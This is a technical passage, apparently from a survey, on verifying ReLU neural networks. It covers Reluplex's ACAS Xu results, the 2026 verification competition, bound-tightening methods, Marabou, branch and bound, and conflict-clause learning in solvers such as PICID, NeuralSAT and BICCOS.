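| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Gurobi's logs showed that it solved a query within about a second if it didn't have to split into cases, and timed out whenever it did. Katz and colleagues think the SMT solvers did poorly because they don't support ReLUs directly and because they use exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, so it's unclear how much of Reluplex's advantage over the SMT solvers came from postponing splits.

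The comparison also didn't test how well the solvers prove properties, because all eight queries were SAT. Gurobi may have been at a disadvantage, because its encoding used a "very large" constant M, which tends to cause more branching. Still, Reluplex solved five queries that no other solver could solve in four hours, and it took less than ten seconds on four of them.

### Ten rules for ACAS Xu

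The more demanding test used ten rules for the aircraft networks. Katz and colleagues checked four of them on most or all of the 45 networks, and the other six on one network each. In the table, depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in the row.

| Rule | Networks | Verdict | Total seconds | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
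| | 4 | timeout | | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
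| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

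The proofs for rule 1 took about 110 hours, or 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network. Rule 6 took 50 hours on a single network. These are long times for such small networks, but 37,000 splits is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues report that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the phases of all the others, because each split also narrowed the bounds of other neurons. The depths in the table, which range from 7% to 23% of the 300 ReLUs, are roughly consistent with this.

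The SAT results for rule 2 turned out to be acceptable violations, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The violation of rule 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

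Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. Solving time rose steeply with the size of the region. At one of these inputs, Reluplex proved robustness within a margin of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but took 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 for 0.05 and 14,560 for 0.1, about 2,400 times as long as for 0.01.

### ACAS Xu in 2026

The 2026 competition used the same ten rules but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186: α,β-CROWN, which won the competition; PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List; and Vibecheck, which two researchers built in about two months with an AI coding assistant. All three returned UNSAT for 139 queries and SAT for 47. Several other tools came close, including CORA with 184 and NeuralSAT with 183.

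The published times identify each query only by a number, but the numbers appear to follow the order of the rules. One sign of this is that the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of rules 3 and 4 are SAT in exactly the places where this order puts them. On this reading, the change since 2017 is enormous:

| Rule | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours per network on average, with 4 timeouts | 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network, no timeouts |
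| 6 | 50 hours | 10 seconds |
| 7 | timeout | violation found in 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | violation found in 11 hours | violation found in 1.4 seconds |

α,β-CROWN found the violation of rule 7 in 0.37 seconds. The network does sometimes advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, which Reluplex could neither find nor rule out.

For rule 2, on the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, the 2026 results contain 34 SAT and 2 UNSAT verdicts, while Reluplex reported 35 SAT and 1 UNSAT. Several of the 2026 tools agree on both UNSAT verdicts. Unless the two versions of the query differ in some detail, Reluplex probably returned a wrong SAT verdict for one network, and a rounding error would be a likely cause.

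Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since the three leading tools all ran on machines with a graphics processor, but the methods have also changed. Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools now compute linear bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and combine this with branch and bound, a search that splits a region whenever its bounds are too loose. None of the three leading tools uses a Reluplex-style simplex search as its main method, and Marabou, Reluplex's successor, did not enter in 2026.

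Queries about two networks at once, which Katz and colleagues could solve only for small networks, are now feasible for ACAS Xu too. The competition's extended track had 50 queries comparing networks with the same structure and 50 about monotonicity, and α,β-CROWN solved all 100. The monotonicity queries are weaker evidence of progress because all 50 were SAT, so the tools only had to find violations. The organisers had not yet published descriptions of these two benchmarks, so it's hard to judge how difficult the comparison queries were.

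At least 92 of the 186 standard queries can be solved without case splits. This is the number solved by SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline and that never splits. SuperSimple runs an adversarial attack, computes bounds for the whole network if the attack fails, and stops without an answer if the bounds are too loose. It found 38 of the 47 violations and proved 54 of the 139 UNSAT queries.

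## Tightening bounds so that fewer neurons need a case split

SuperSimple could prove 54 ACAS Xu queries without case splits because bounds on the neurons were enough. Suppose a verifier has shown that a neuron's weighted sum always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. Such a neuron is stable, and its ReLU becomes a linear equation. Only unstable neurons, for which l < 0 < u, can need a split. If 40 of a network's 300 ReLUs are unstable, there are at most 2⁴⁰ cases instead of 2³⁰⁰. Tighter bounds also help with the neurons that stay unstable, because they allow a closer linear approximation of the ReLU.

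More precise methods of computing bounds generally take longer. The |x| network from the Reluplex run is small enough to compare these methods by hand. It has b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. This time x ranges from −1 to 1, and the forbidden output is y ≥ 1.5. The largest true output is 1, so the query is UNSAT, but both neurons are unstable.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. To get the upper bound of a neuron's weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to get the lower bound. The ReLU then maps the range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. One pass takes time proportional to the size of the network.

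In the example, b₁ and b₂ both range from −1 to 1, so interval arithmetic bounds f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1, and y between 0 and 2, which doesn't exclude 1.5. It treats f₁ and f₂ as independent, although f₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and f₂ only at x = −1. In a deep network such errors accumulate, since every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a solver called Planet, which replaces each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities:

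- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

Between l and u, the graph of a ReLU is a line with one bend, and the third inequality bounds it from above by the straight line joining its two ends. The three inequalities enclose a triangle, which contains the whole graph and many points off it. The relaxed problem is therefore an over-approximation of the original.

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, which gives f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a case split.

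The size of the triangle depends on the bounds. At b = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l). This upper limit is 0.5 when b ranges from −1 to 1, and only about 0.09 when b ranges from −0.1 to 1.

Some queries still need a split. Suppose the query is whether y can exceed both x and −x by at least 0.25. It can't, because y equals the larger of the two, but the triangles allow x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.5 and y = 1. The solver can rule this out by splitting on the first neuron. If that neuron is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ = −x is never positive, the second neuron is inactive, and y = x. If the first neuron is inactive, the second is active and y = −x. In neither case can y exceed both x and −x. Because one split fixes the phases of both neurons, the solver needs two cases instead of four.

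### Bounds from linear programs

Together, the triangles and the network's equations form a linear program, and a solver can minimise and maximise any neuron's value in it. Planet starts from interval bounds, solves these two problems for each neuron, builds thinner triangles from the new bounds, and repeats until the bounds hardly change. The program also includes the forbidden outputs, so the new bounds only have to hold for inputs that might violate the property, and can be narrower than the neuron's full range over the allowed inputs.

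After each choice of a phase during the search, Planet first pushes ranges forwards and backwards through the network to find other phases that now follow. This is much faster than solving a linear program. Ehlers gives the example of a max-pooling neuron with two input neurons, one with a value between 0 and 1.5 and the other with a value between 0.1 and 2. If the solver makes the first input neuron inactive, its value is 0, so the second must be the maximum.

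Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The SMT solver Yices and the optimiser Gurobi were both too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. When Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input, both became much faster, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most queries. This suggests that the constraints contributed more to the speed-up than Planet's specialised search did.

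The method had clear limits on images. For a handwritten-digit network with 2²¹⁰ conceivable phase combinations, Planet took 107 seconds to prove that no change of up to 8% in the inner pixels could turn a particular 3 into a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it found no answer in four hours.

Solving linear programs for every neuron also takes a lot of computation. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) write in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that it takes too much for large networks, and that most verifiers now compute bounds with methods that need less.

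### Symbolic linear bounds

Symbolic methods track how neurons depend on each other without solving a linear program. The best known, DeepPoly and CROWN, give every unstable neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. The upper bound is the top edge of the triangle. The lower bound is f ≥ αb, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the triangle's two lower edges.

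To bound an output, the method writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron by one of its two linear bounds, depending on the sign of its weight. It then does the same for the layer before, and continues until the expression contains only the network's inputs. Only then does it insert the range of the inputs. In the example, this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

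which is as good as the linear program's answer and takes only a little arithmetic. For a real network, every layer needs its own backward pass, so the method costs more than interval arithmetic, but each pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

However, each neuron gets only one lower line, while the triangle has two, so a poor choice of slope can give loose bounds. In the example, the lower bound on the output is (α₁ − α₂)x. If the slopes are equal, this is 0, which is the true minimum. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the bound is x, which can be as low as −1, worse than the interval bound of 0.

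### How Marabou combines bounds and simplex

Marabou appeared in 2019 as a rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine and an early form of symbolic bounds. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a much-changed version that can compute bounds in seven ways, from interval arithmetic to mixed-integer programs, and uses DeepPoly/CROWN by default.

The search repeats the same steps for every combination of phases it reaches:

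1. Tighten the bounds, using whatever phases the search has fixed so far.
2. Look for a solution of the relaxed problem, in which triangles replace the unstable ReLUs.
3. If there is none, close this branch. If the solution satisfies the real ReLUs too, return SAT.
4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron, split on it and repeat the procedure for both cases.

A case split narrows one neuron's bounds, and the next round of bound tightening uses them to narrow bounds in later layers, which may make more neurons stable. The simplex engine can also derive bounds from the equations it rearranges.

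Some of the gains come from engineering. Marabou 2.0 represents every split as a change of bounds, as described in the encoding section, so the simplex engine never rebuilds its tableau. This cuts the engine's running time by more than half. Wu and colleagues also report that a better data structure made the initial round of bound propagation about 60 times faster.

One test compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, allowing one processor core and an hour per query. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The test covered all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

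### The sum of infeasibilities

The largest change to the search is to step 2. When a solution of the relaxed problem violates some ReLUs, Reluplex repairs them one at a time. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) point out that such a repair can break the linear constraints again, so the solver may alternate between fixing ReLUs and fixing linear constraints until it splits. Their procedure, DeepSoI, is now Marabou's default. It keeps the linear constraints satisfied throughout and reduces the total error of the ReLUs instead of repairing them individually.

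The error of one neuron is

min(f − b, f)

The first term is 0 when the neuron behaves as an active ReLU, and the second is 0 when it behaves as an inactive one. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle. The sum of infeasibilities adds these errors over all neurons, and it is 0 exactly when every ReLU constraint holds.

The minimum makes this sum nonlinear, but if the solver picks one of the two terms for each neuron, the sum becomes linear and simplex can minimise it. A solution with cost 0 is a real violation. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ ways to pick the terms, so DeepSoI samples them:

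1. Start with the terms that match the current solution.
2. Switch the term of one random neuron and minimise the new sum.
3. Keep the switch if the cost went down. If it went up by Δ, keep the switch with probability e^(−10Δ), which lets the search escape from local minima.
4. Stop when the cost reaches 0. After two rejected switches, give up and split.

Suppose the forbidden output of the |x| network is y ≥ 0.9, so the query is SAT. The relaxed problem might return x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.45, where the total error is 0.9. If the solver picks the active term for the first neuron and the inactive term for the second, the sum is (f₁ − x) + f₂, which equals y − x. Minimising this sum leads to a point such as x = y = 0.9, where it is 0, so the solver finds a violation without splitting.

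Sampling is much less useful for proving UNSAT, because the solver would have to try every pick. In the earlier query, where y had to exceed both x and −x by 0.25, all four picks have a minimum cost of 0.25. The solver can try every pick when there are only two neurons, but realistic networks have too many picks for this, so it still needs the surrounding search with case splits.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on 990 queries about image networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Each run used one processor core and had a one-hour time limit. All the methods in the table started from the same DeepPoly bounds.

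| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Tree search with a linear program at each step | 463 |
| Same search with the sum of infeasibilities | 711 |
| Same, with a new rule for choosing the neuron to split | 730 |
| Mixed-integer encoding, solved by Gurobi | 673 |

The first two rows differ only in the use of the sum of infeasibilities, so the 248 additional queries are good evidence for the method. Gurobi also did far better here than in the 2017 comparison with Reluplex. The benchmarks differ, but good starting bounds probably explain part of the improvement, because they replace the very large constant M with a small one for each neuron.

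### Choosing the neuron to split

A bad split can leave a case that is as hard as the original problem. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, proposed to avoid this with a quantity they call polarity:

p = (l + u)/(u − l)

Polarity is 0 when the bounds are symmetric around 0 and approaches 1 or −1 as they become lopsided. A neuron with bounds −0.1 and 1 has a polarity of about 0.82. Making it inactive confines b to a narrow range and probably gives an easy problem, but making it active changes little. The rule therefore gives priority to neurons with a polarity close to 0. It applies only to the first 5% of the unstable neurons, counted from the input side, because early neurons influence more of the others.

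The solver can also use polarity to choose which case to try first. The phase with the wider range is more likely to contain a violation, so trying it first can save time on SAT queries.

The newer rule in the table uses pseudo-impact, which comes from the DeepSoI search. Whenever the search switches a neuron's term, it records how much the objective value changed, and the solver later splits on the neuron with the largest running average. Early in the search there are too few records, so the solver makes the first few splits in a fixed order. Using pseudo-impact instead of the polarity rule solved 11 more queries about networks that steer aircraft along taxiways, but 5 fewer about one of the digit networks.

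### Splitting the work between processors

The different cases of a split are independent, so separate processors can solve them. The 2020 paper does this with an algorithm called split-and-conquer:

1. Divide the query into as many subproblems as there are processors.
2. Give each subproblem a time limit.
3. If a subproblem runs out of time, divide it into four, and give each part a limit 1.5 times as long.
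4. Return SAT as soon as any subproblem is SAT, and UNSAT when all of them are UNSAT.

Time spent on a subproblem that reaches its time limit is wasted, but on an UNSAT query this happens in fewer than a quarter of the solver calls. Balanced splits matter even more when subproblems run in parallel than on a single processor. If one split gives subproblems of 10 and 300 seconds and another gives 150 and 160, the total work is the same, but two processors finish the second pair in 160 seconds instead of 300.

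The algorithm can divide a query by fixing a neuron's phase or by cutting the range of one input in half. Wu and colleagues tested both on 680 queries with an hour each:

| Configuration | Cores | ACAS Xu (180) | Taxiing (200) | Digits (300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Dividing inputs | 8 | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Dividing by phase | 8 | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
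| All techniques | 8 | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |

Dividing inputs worked well on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. On the image networks, it did worse with eight cores than the ordinary search did with one. These networks have between 128 and 2,048 inputs, and halving the range of a single pixel hardly changes any neuron's bounds. Marabou 2.0 therefore divides inputs only if the network has at most ten.

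The last row includes a preparatory step that tightens bounds by trial. The solver temporarily fixes each unstable neuron in its less likely phase and tries to solve the query within two seconds. If the result is UNSAT, the neuron must be in the other phase, so the solver fixes it there permanently.

Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers, using five of the hardest ACAS Xu queries that are UNSAT. The running time fell steadily as the number of workers rose to more than a hundred. Beyond that the gains levelled off, but by then the queries took only a few minutes.

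### Branch and bound without simplex

α,β-CROWN does without simplex in its main search. It treats verification as a minimisation problem. The property becomes an extra layer at the end of the network with a single output, which is negative only if the property fails. For robustness, this could be the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one. If the smallest possible output is at least 0, the property holds.

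The verifier computes a lower bound on this output. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, so the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its two phases and bounds each case separately. It drops every case whose bound is not negative and keeps splitting the others. If a case still has a negative bound after all its neurons have fixed phases, the verifier can construct a real violation from it.

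This is the same tree of phases that an SMT solver explores. Marabou closes a branch when the relaxed problem has no solution, and α,β-CROWN closes one when the lower bound excludes a violation. If both used the exact optimum of the same linear program, they would close the same branches. The DeepSoI paper describes SMT solvers and branch and bound as related methods that differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose splits.

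The main difference is the work at each node of the tree. α,β-CROWN uses symbolic linear bounds of the CROWN type and improves them by adjusting two sets of numbers:

- **α** is the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line. Instead of fixing it by a rule, the verifier adjusts it by gradient ascent, the same kind of method that trains neural networks. In the |x| example, this would move the slopes from 1 and 0 towards equal values and raise the lower bound from −1 to 0.
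- **β** accounts for the splits. If a split requires b ≥ 0, then βb is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so subtracting it from the output can only lower the result. The minimum of the new expression is therefore still a valid lower bound, and it can be much better than the old one. For example, the smallest value of x between −1 and 1 is −1. If a split requires x ≥ 0, subtracting βx with β = 1 leaves 0, which is the correct minimum for that case.

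The verifier optimises the bounds of the hidden layers and the output together, according to the team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. For small networks, it also gives these bounds to a mixed-integer solver. It can also add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation.

This design is fast partly because its bounds need only matrix multiplications and gradients, which graphics processors handle well, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. Simplex is harder to run in parallel because it makes a long series of small changes that depend on each other. The optimisation can also stop at any time, because every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, while a simplex run that stops halfway usually proves nothing. However, the bounds may be looser than those of a fully solved linear program, so the tree can need more splits.

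The 2020 experiments give some indication of this trade-off without graphics processors. They compared Marabou with Neurify, a verifier that uses symbolic bounds that are quick to compute and splits eagerly, and ran both on eight cores. On the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Neurify proved 133 queries UNSAT in a total of 1,438 seconds, while the best Marabou configuration took 53,717 seconds for 131. On the digit networks, which are deeper and have far more inputs, Neurify was still quick on the queries it solved but proved only 153, against Marabou's 185.

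It is harder to separate the effect of α,β-CROWN's algorithm from that of its hardware. Wu and colleagues left it out of their 2022 comparison because it runs on GPUs and their prototype does not. In the 2023 competition, Marabou came second overall and first among the tools that used only CPUs, so simplex-based search was still competitive then.

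## Learning clauses from infeasible cases

When Marabou's standard search or a basic branch and bound finds that a branch is infeasible, it doesn't reuse the reason for the failure. The same reason may apply in many other branches, where the solver has to discover it again. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a standard technique in SAT solvers, avoids this repetition. After each failure, the solver looks for a small subset of its choices that is enough to cause the failure, and forbids that combination for the rest of the search.

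### What a clause rules out

For a ReLU network, the choices are phases. Suppose the solver has made neurons 4, 9 and 17 active and neuron 20 inactive, and the resulting problem has no solution. If the phases of neurons 9 and 20 are enough to cause this, the solver can add the conflict clause

neuron 9 is inactive or neuron 20 is active

The two alternatives in this clause are called literals. A clause with c literals forbids one combination of phases for c neurons and leaves the other n − c unconstrained, so it rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ phase combinations. In an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, a clause with 40 literals rules out 2²⁶⁰ combinations. If 10 of those literals are enough, the shorter clause rules out 2²⁹⁰, about a billion times as many.

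When all but one of the clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. If the solver makes neuron 9 active in another part of the tree, neuron 20 must be active too, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

The trivial clause lists every decision on the failed path, so here it has four literals. It is valid, but it doesn't help within the same search tree because it rules out only the branch that the solver has just closed. The benefit of clause learning therefore depends on finding a shorter clause.

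### The Farkas certificate

In the encoding from the second section, every case that the solver checks is a list of linear equations with 0 on the right-hand side, together with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each variable. If such a problem has no solution, a Farkas certificate proves it. The certificate consists of one weight per equation. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them up gives an expression

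c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₖxₖ

that must equal 0 in any solution. Its largest possible value is the sum of cⱼuⱼ over the positive coefficients and cⱼlⱼ over the negative ones. If this value is below 0, no solution exists. Isac and colleagues use a version of Farkas' lemma which guarantees that every infeasible problem of this form has such weights, and a solver can construct them while it solves the linear program.

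In the example network with the forbidden output o ≤ −2, suppose the solver makes neuron 1 active, which lowers the upper bound of a₁ to 0. The weights (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) turn the five equations into:

| Weight | Weighted left-hand side |
|---|---|
| 1 | i₁ − i₂ − b₁ |
| −1 | −2i₂ − i₃ + b₂ |
| −1 | −f₂ + f₁ + o |
| −1 | −f₁ + b₁ + a₁ |
| 1 | f₂ − b₂ − a₂ |

All the b and f variables cancel, and the sum is

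i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o

Since i₁ is at most 1, o is at most −2, a₁ is at most 0, and i₂, i₃ and a₂ are at least 0, the sum is at most −1. It can't be 0, so this case is infeasible.

The certificate also shows which decisions caused the infeasibility. The bounds on i₁, i₂, i₃ and o come from the query, and a₂ ≥ 0 holds for every ReLU. Only a₁ ≤ 0 comes from a decision, so the solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive".

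The other case, where neuron 1 is inactive, has a simpler certificate. Here f₁ is at most 0. A weight of −1 on the third equation and 0 on the rest gives f₁ − f₂ + o, which is at most −2. The solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is active", which contradicts the first clause, so the query is UNSAT.

Suppose the solver had made neuron 2 active before it split on neuron 1. The trivial clauses would mention neuron 2, so the solver would still have to examine the cases in which neuron 2 is inactive. But neither certificate uses the phase of neuron 2, so the two learned clauses rule out those cases too. A solver that checks complete phase combinations can stop after two linear problems instead of four.

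*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), which presents a solver design without experiments, gives the general argument. An input that agreed with every phase used in the certificate would satisfy constraints that the certificate proves infeasible, so every actual solution must differ in at least one of those phases.

### Clause learning in PICID

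PICID gets its conflict clauses from these certificates. In larger networks, a certificate often uses bounds that the solver deduced earlier from a ReLU, which Isac and colleagues call lemmas. The algorithm therefore has to trace each bound back to its origin:

1. List the bounds that the certificate uses, and ignore those that belong to the query.
2. If a bound comes from a decision, add the opposite phase to the clause.
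3. If bounds come from lemmas, first discard any lemmas that the proof can do without.
4. Go through the certificate of each remaining lemma in the same way.

This process ends because a lemma's certificate can depend only on earlier lemmas. In the example, neither certificate uses the lemma that neuron 2 is always active, so the algorithm discards it. PICID extracts the clause from an existing proof, so it avoids the repeated linear programs that Ehlers's solver Planet used to search for its clauses.

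The SAT solver CaDiCaL manages the search, and Marabou does the arithmetic. They communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for connecting a SAT solver to a theory solver. CaDiCaL has one Boolean variable for the phase of each ReLU. When it sets a phase, Marabou changes the corresponding bounds, tightens others and returns any phases that follow. If CaDiCaL needs a clause explaining one of these phases, Marabou constructs it with the algorithm above. If Marabou finds a case infeasible, it returns a conflict clause, CaDiCaL backtracks, and Marabou restores its earlier bounds. PICID chooses the next decision by combining Marabou's rule with VSIDS, a SAT heuristic that favours variables involved in recent conflicts.

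Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. The time limit was 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and the digit networks, and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. The table gives the number of queries proved UNSAT, followed by the average time on those that every method solved.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Marabou | PICID | PICID, 16 cores |
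|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 82 (522 s) | 95 (226 s) | 110 (128 s) |
| Cersyve | 64–198 | 7 (174 s) | 8 (64 s) | 10 (30 s) |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 202 (94 s) | 246 (19 s) | 263 (9 s) |
| Handwritten digits | 512–1,024 | 165 (343 s) | 209 (75 s) | 215 (50 s) |

On one core, PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times as fast as Marabou on these UNSAT queries. The results for SAT queries were mixed. On the digit networks, PICID found 25 violations on one core, while Marabou found 36. This is plausible because clauses help to exclude cases, and a SAT query needs only one satisfying case.

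This comparison tests the CDCL design fairly well. Both programs use the same arithmetic engine and ran without graphics processors, so the difference doesn't come from better bounds or faster hardware. But PICID also chooses its splits differently, which may account for some of the gain.

But better bounds can matter more than learned clauses. NeuralSAT, which has both clause learning and symbolic bounds, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in the same experiment. On the queries that all methods solved, it took 49 seconds on average, less than half as long as PICID on 16 cores. Isac and colleagues left symbolic bounds out of PICID because detailed proofs for them are hard to produce.

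### NeuralSAT: clauses and symbolic bounds

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduced NeuralSAT as a DPLL(T) solver whose theory solver relies on bounds of the CROWN type. After each decision, NeuralSAT does the following:

1. Apply the clauses to find phases that now follow.
2. Check with a linear program whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with each other and with the allowed inputs.
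3. Tighten the input ranges and compute new bounds for the whole network.
4. If the bounds exclude the forbidden output, learn a clause and backtrack.
5. Otherwise, fix the phase of every neuron that the new bounds make stable, and split on another neuron.

General SMT solvers usually avoid checking every variable for consequences, as step 5 does, because it takes too long. In NeuralSAT, this check added only about 4% to the running time on average, because the bound computation already produces the hidden neurons' bounds.

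NeuralSAT finds the responsible choices by tracing how phases followed from each other. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with four clauses:

- neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active
- neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 3 is active or neuron 5 is active
- neuron 2 is inactive or neuron 4 is active
- neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 4 is inactive

Suppose the third decision made neuron 5 inactive, and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. The first three clauses then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which violates the fourth clause. The solver works backwards by resolution, which merges two clauses that contain opposite phases of the same neuron and drops that neuron. Eliminating neurons 3, 4 and 2 in turn leaves the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". The fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver returns to the third decision and makes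 neuron 1 inactive there.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 nodes or 50 seconds, up to three times. At each restart, it discards its decisions but keeps its clauses, and it uses a different order of splits. Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard queries about image networks, after removing queries that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. With restarts, NeuralSAT solved 58 queries, 20 more than without them.

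This is a large gain, but both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of clause learning. A restart can also help by replacing a bad order of splits. Duong and colleagues expect restarts to have little value without learned clauses, but they would have needed a version with restarts and no clause learning to test this.

### DeepCDCL: learning clauses in parallel

*DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects Marabou to Z3, which serves as the SAT solver. It shortens clauses by elastic filtering, which Ehlers had already used in Planet. Elastic filtering allows each decision on the failed path to be violated by some amount, called its slack, and solves a linear program to minimize the total slack. It then enforces the decision with the most slack and solves the program again, repeating these steps until the program has no solution. The enforced decisions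 then form the clause.

This requires solving many linear programs, so DeepCDCL does it in separate threads. In the experiments, ten threads searched for violations without waiting for clauses, while ten others analysed failed paths and put the resulting clauses in a shared pool.

On what appear to be the ACAS Xu queries, DeepCDCL proved 47 more queries UNSAT than Marabou and found 2 more violations, with a 30-minute limit per query. On 470 digit queries with a one-hour limit, it proved 4 more UNSAT than Marabou but found 6 fewer violations. On one digit query, a few short clauses let DeepCDCL prove UNSAT after exploring 17 states, compared with 179 for Marabou.

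The totals are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues also limited how often the solver divides the input region and simplified the data structures that Marabou uses for backtracking. Since dividing inputs works well on ACAS Xu, some of the 47 additional proofs may come from the first change.

### Clauses as cutting planes

α,β-CROWN can use infeasible branches in another way. Zhou and colleagues developed this method, called BICCOS, which turns each infeasible combination into a linear inequality. Its variables are the phase variables δ from the mixed-integer encoding, written z here (1 for active, 0 for inactive). If neurons 1 and 3 can't both be inactive, the inequality is

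z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

In general, if the neurons in a set P cannot all be active while those in a set N are all inactive, the sum of z over P minus the sum of z over N is at most |P| − 1, where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

Unlike a clause, such a cutting plane, or cut, can also exclude fractional values in the relaxed problem. The one above excludes z₁ = z₃ = 0.4, for example, so it can tighten the bounds before the solver has split on either neuron.

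Like a trivial clause, a cut that lists every split on the failed path is useless in the rest of the same tree. BICCOS therefore shortens the cut. It records how much each split improved the lower bound, drops some of the splits that contributed least, and recomputes the bound. If the bound still proves the case infeasible, the shorter cut is valid, and the procedure repeats until the proof fails. BICCOS also searches the tree breadth-first, because branches near the root involve fewer splits and so give shorter cuts.

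Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN, the version without these cuts, with the same branch-and-bound algorithm and the same rule for choosing splits. The table shows the percentage of queries verified. The upper limit excludes queries known to have a violation. The last column shows the share of the remaining gap that the cuts closed.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With learned cuts | Upper limit | Gap closed |
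|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit network | 71.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 100% |
| Six CIFAR-10 networks, average | 48.2 | 51.6 | 56.4 | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 12% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 23% |

Because the two versions share so much, this is good evidence that learned constraints help even a verifier that already computes strong bounds and runs on a graphics processor. It doesn't show that ordinary clauses would help as much, because the cuts work partly by tightening the bounds.

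BICCOS can also search several shallow trees before the main search and share the cuts between them. Adding this step to the basic version raised the verified percentage on two of ten benchmarks and lowered it on four, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a significant improvement.

### Reusing clauses in later queries

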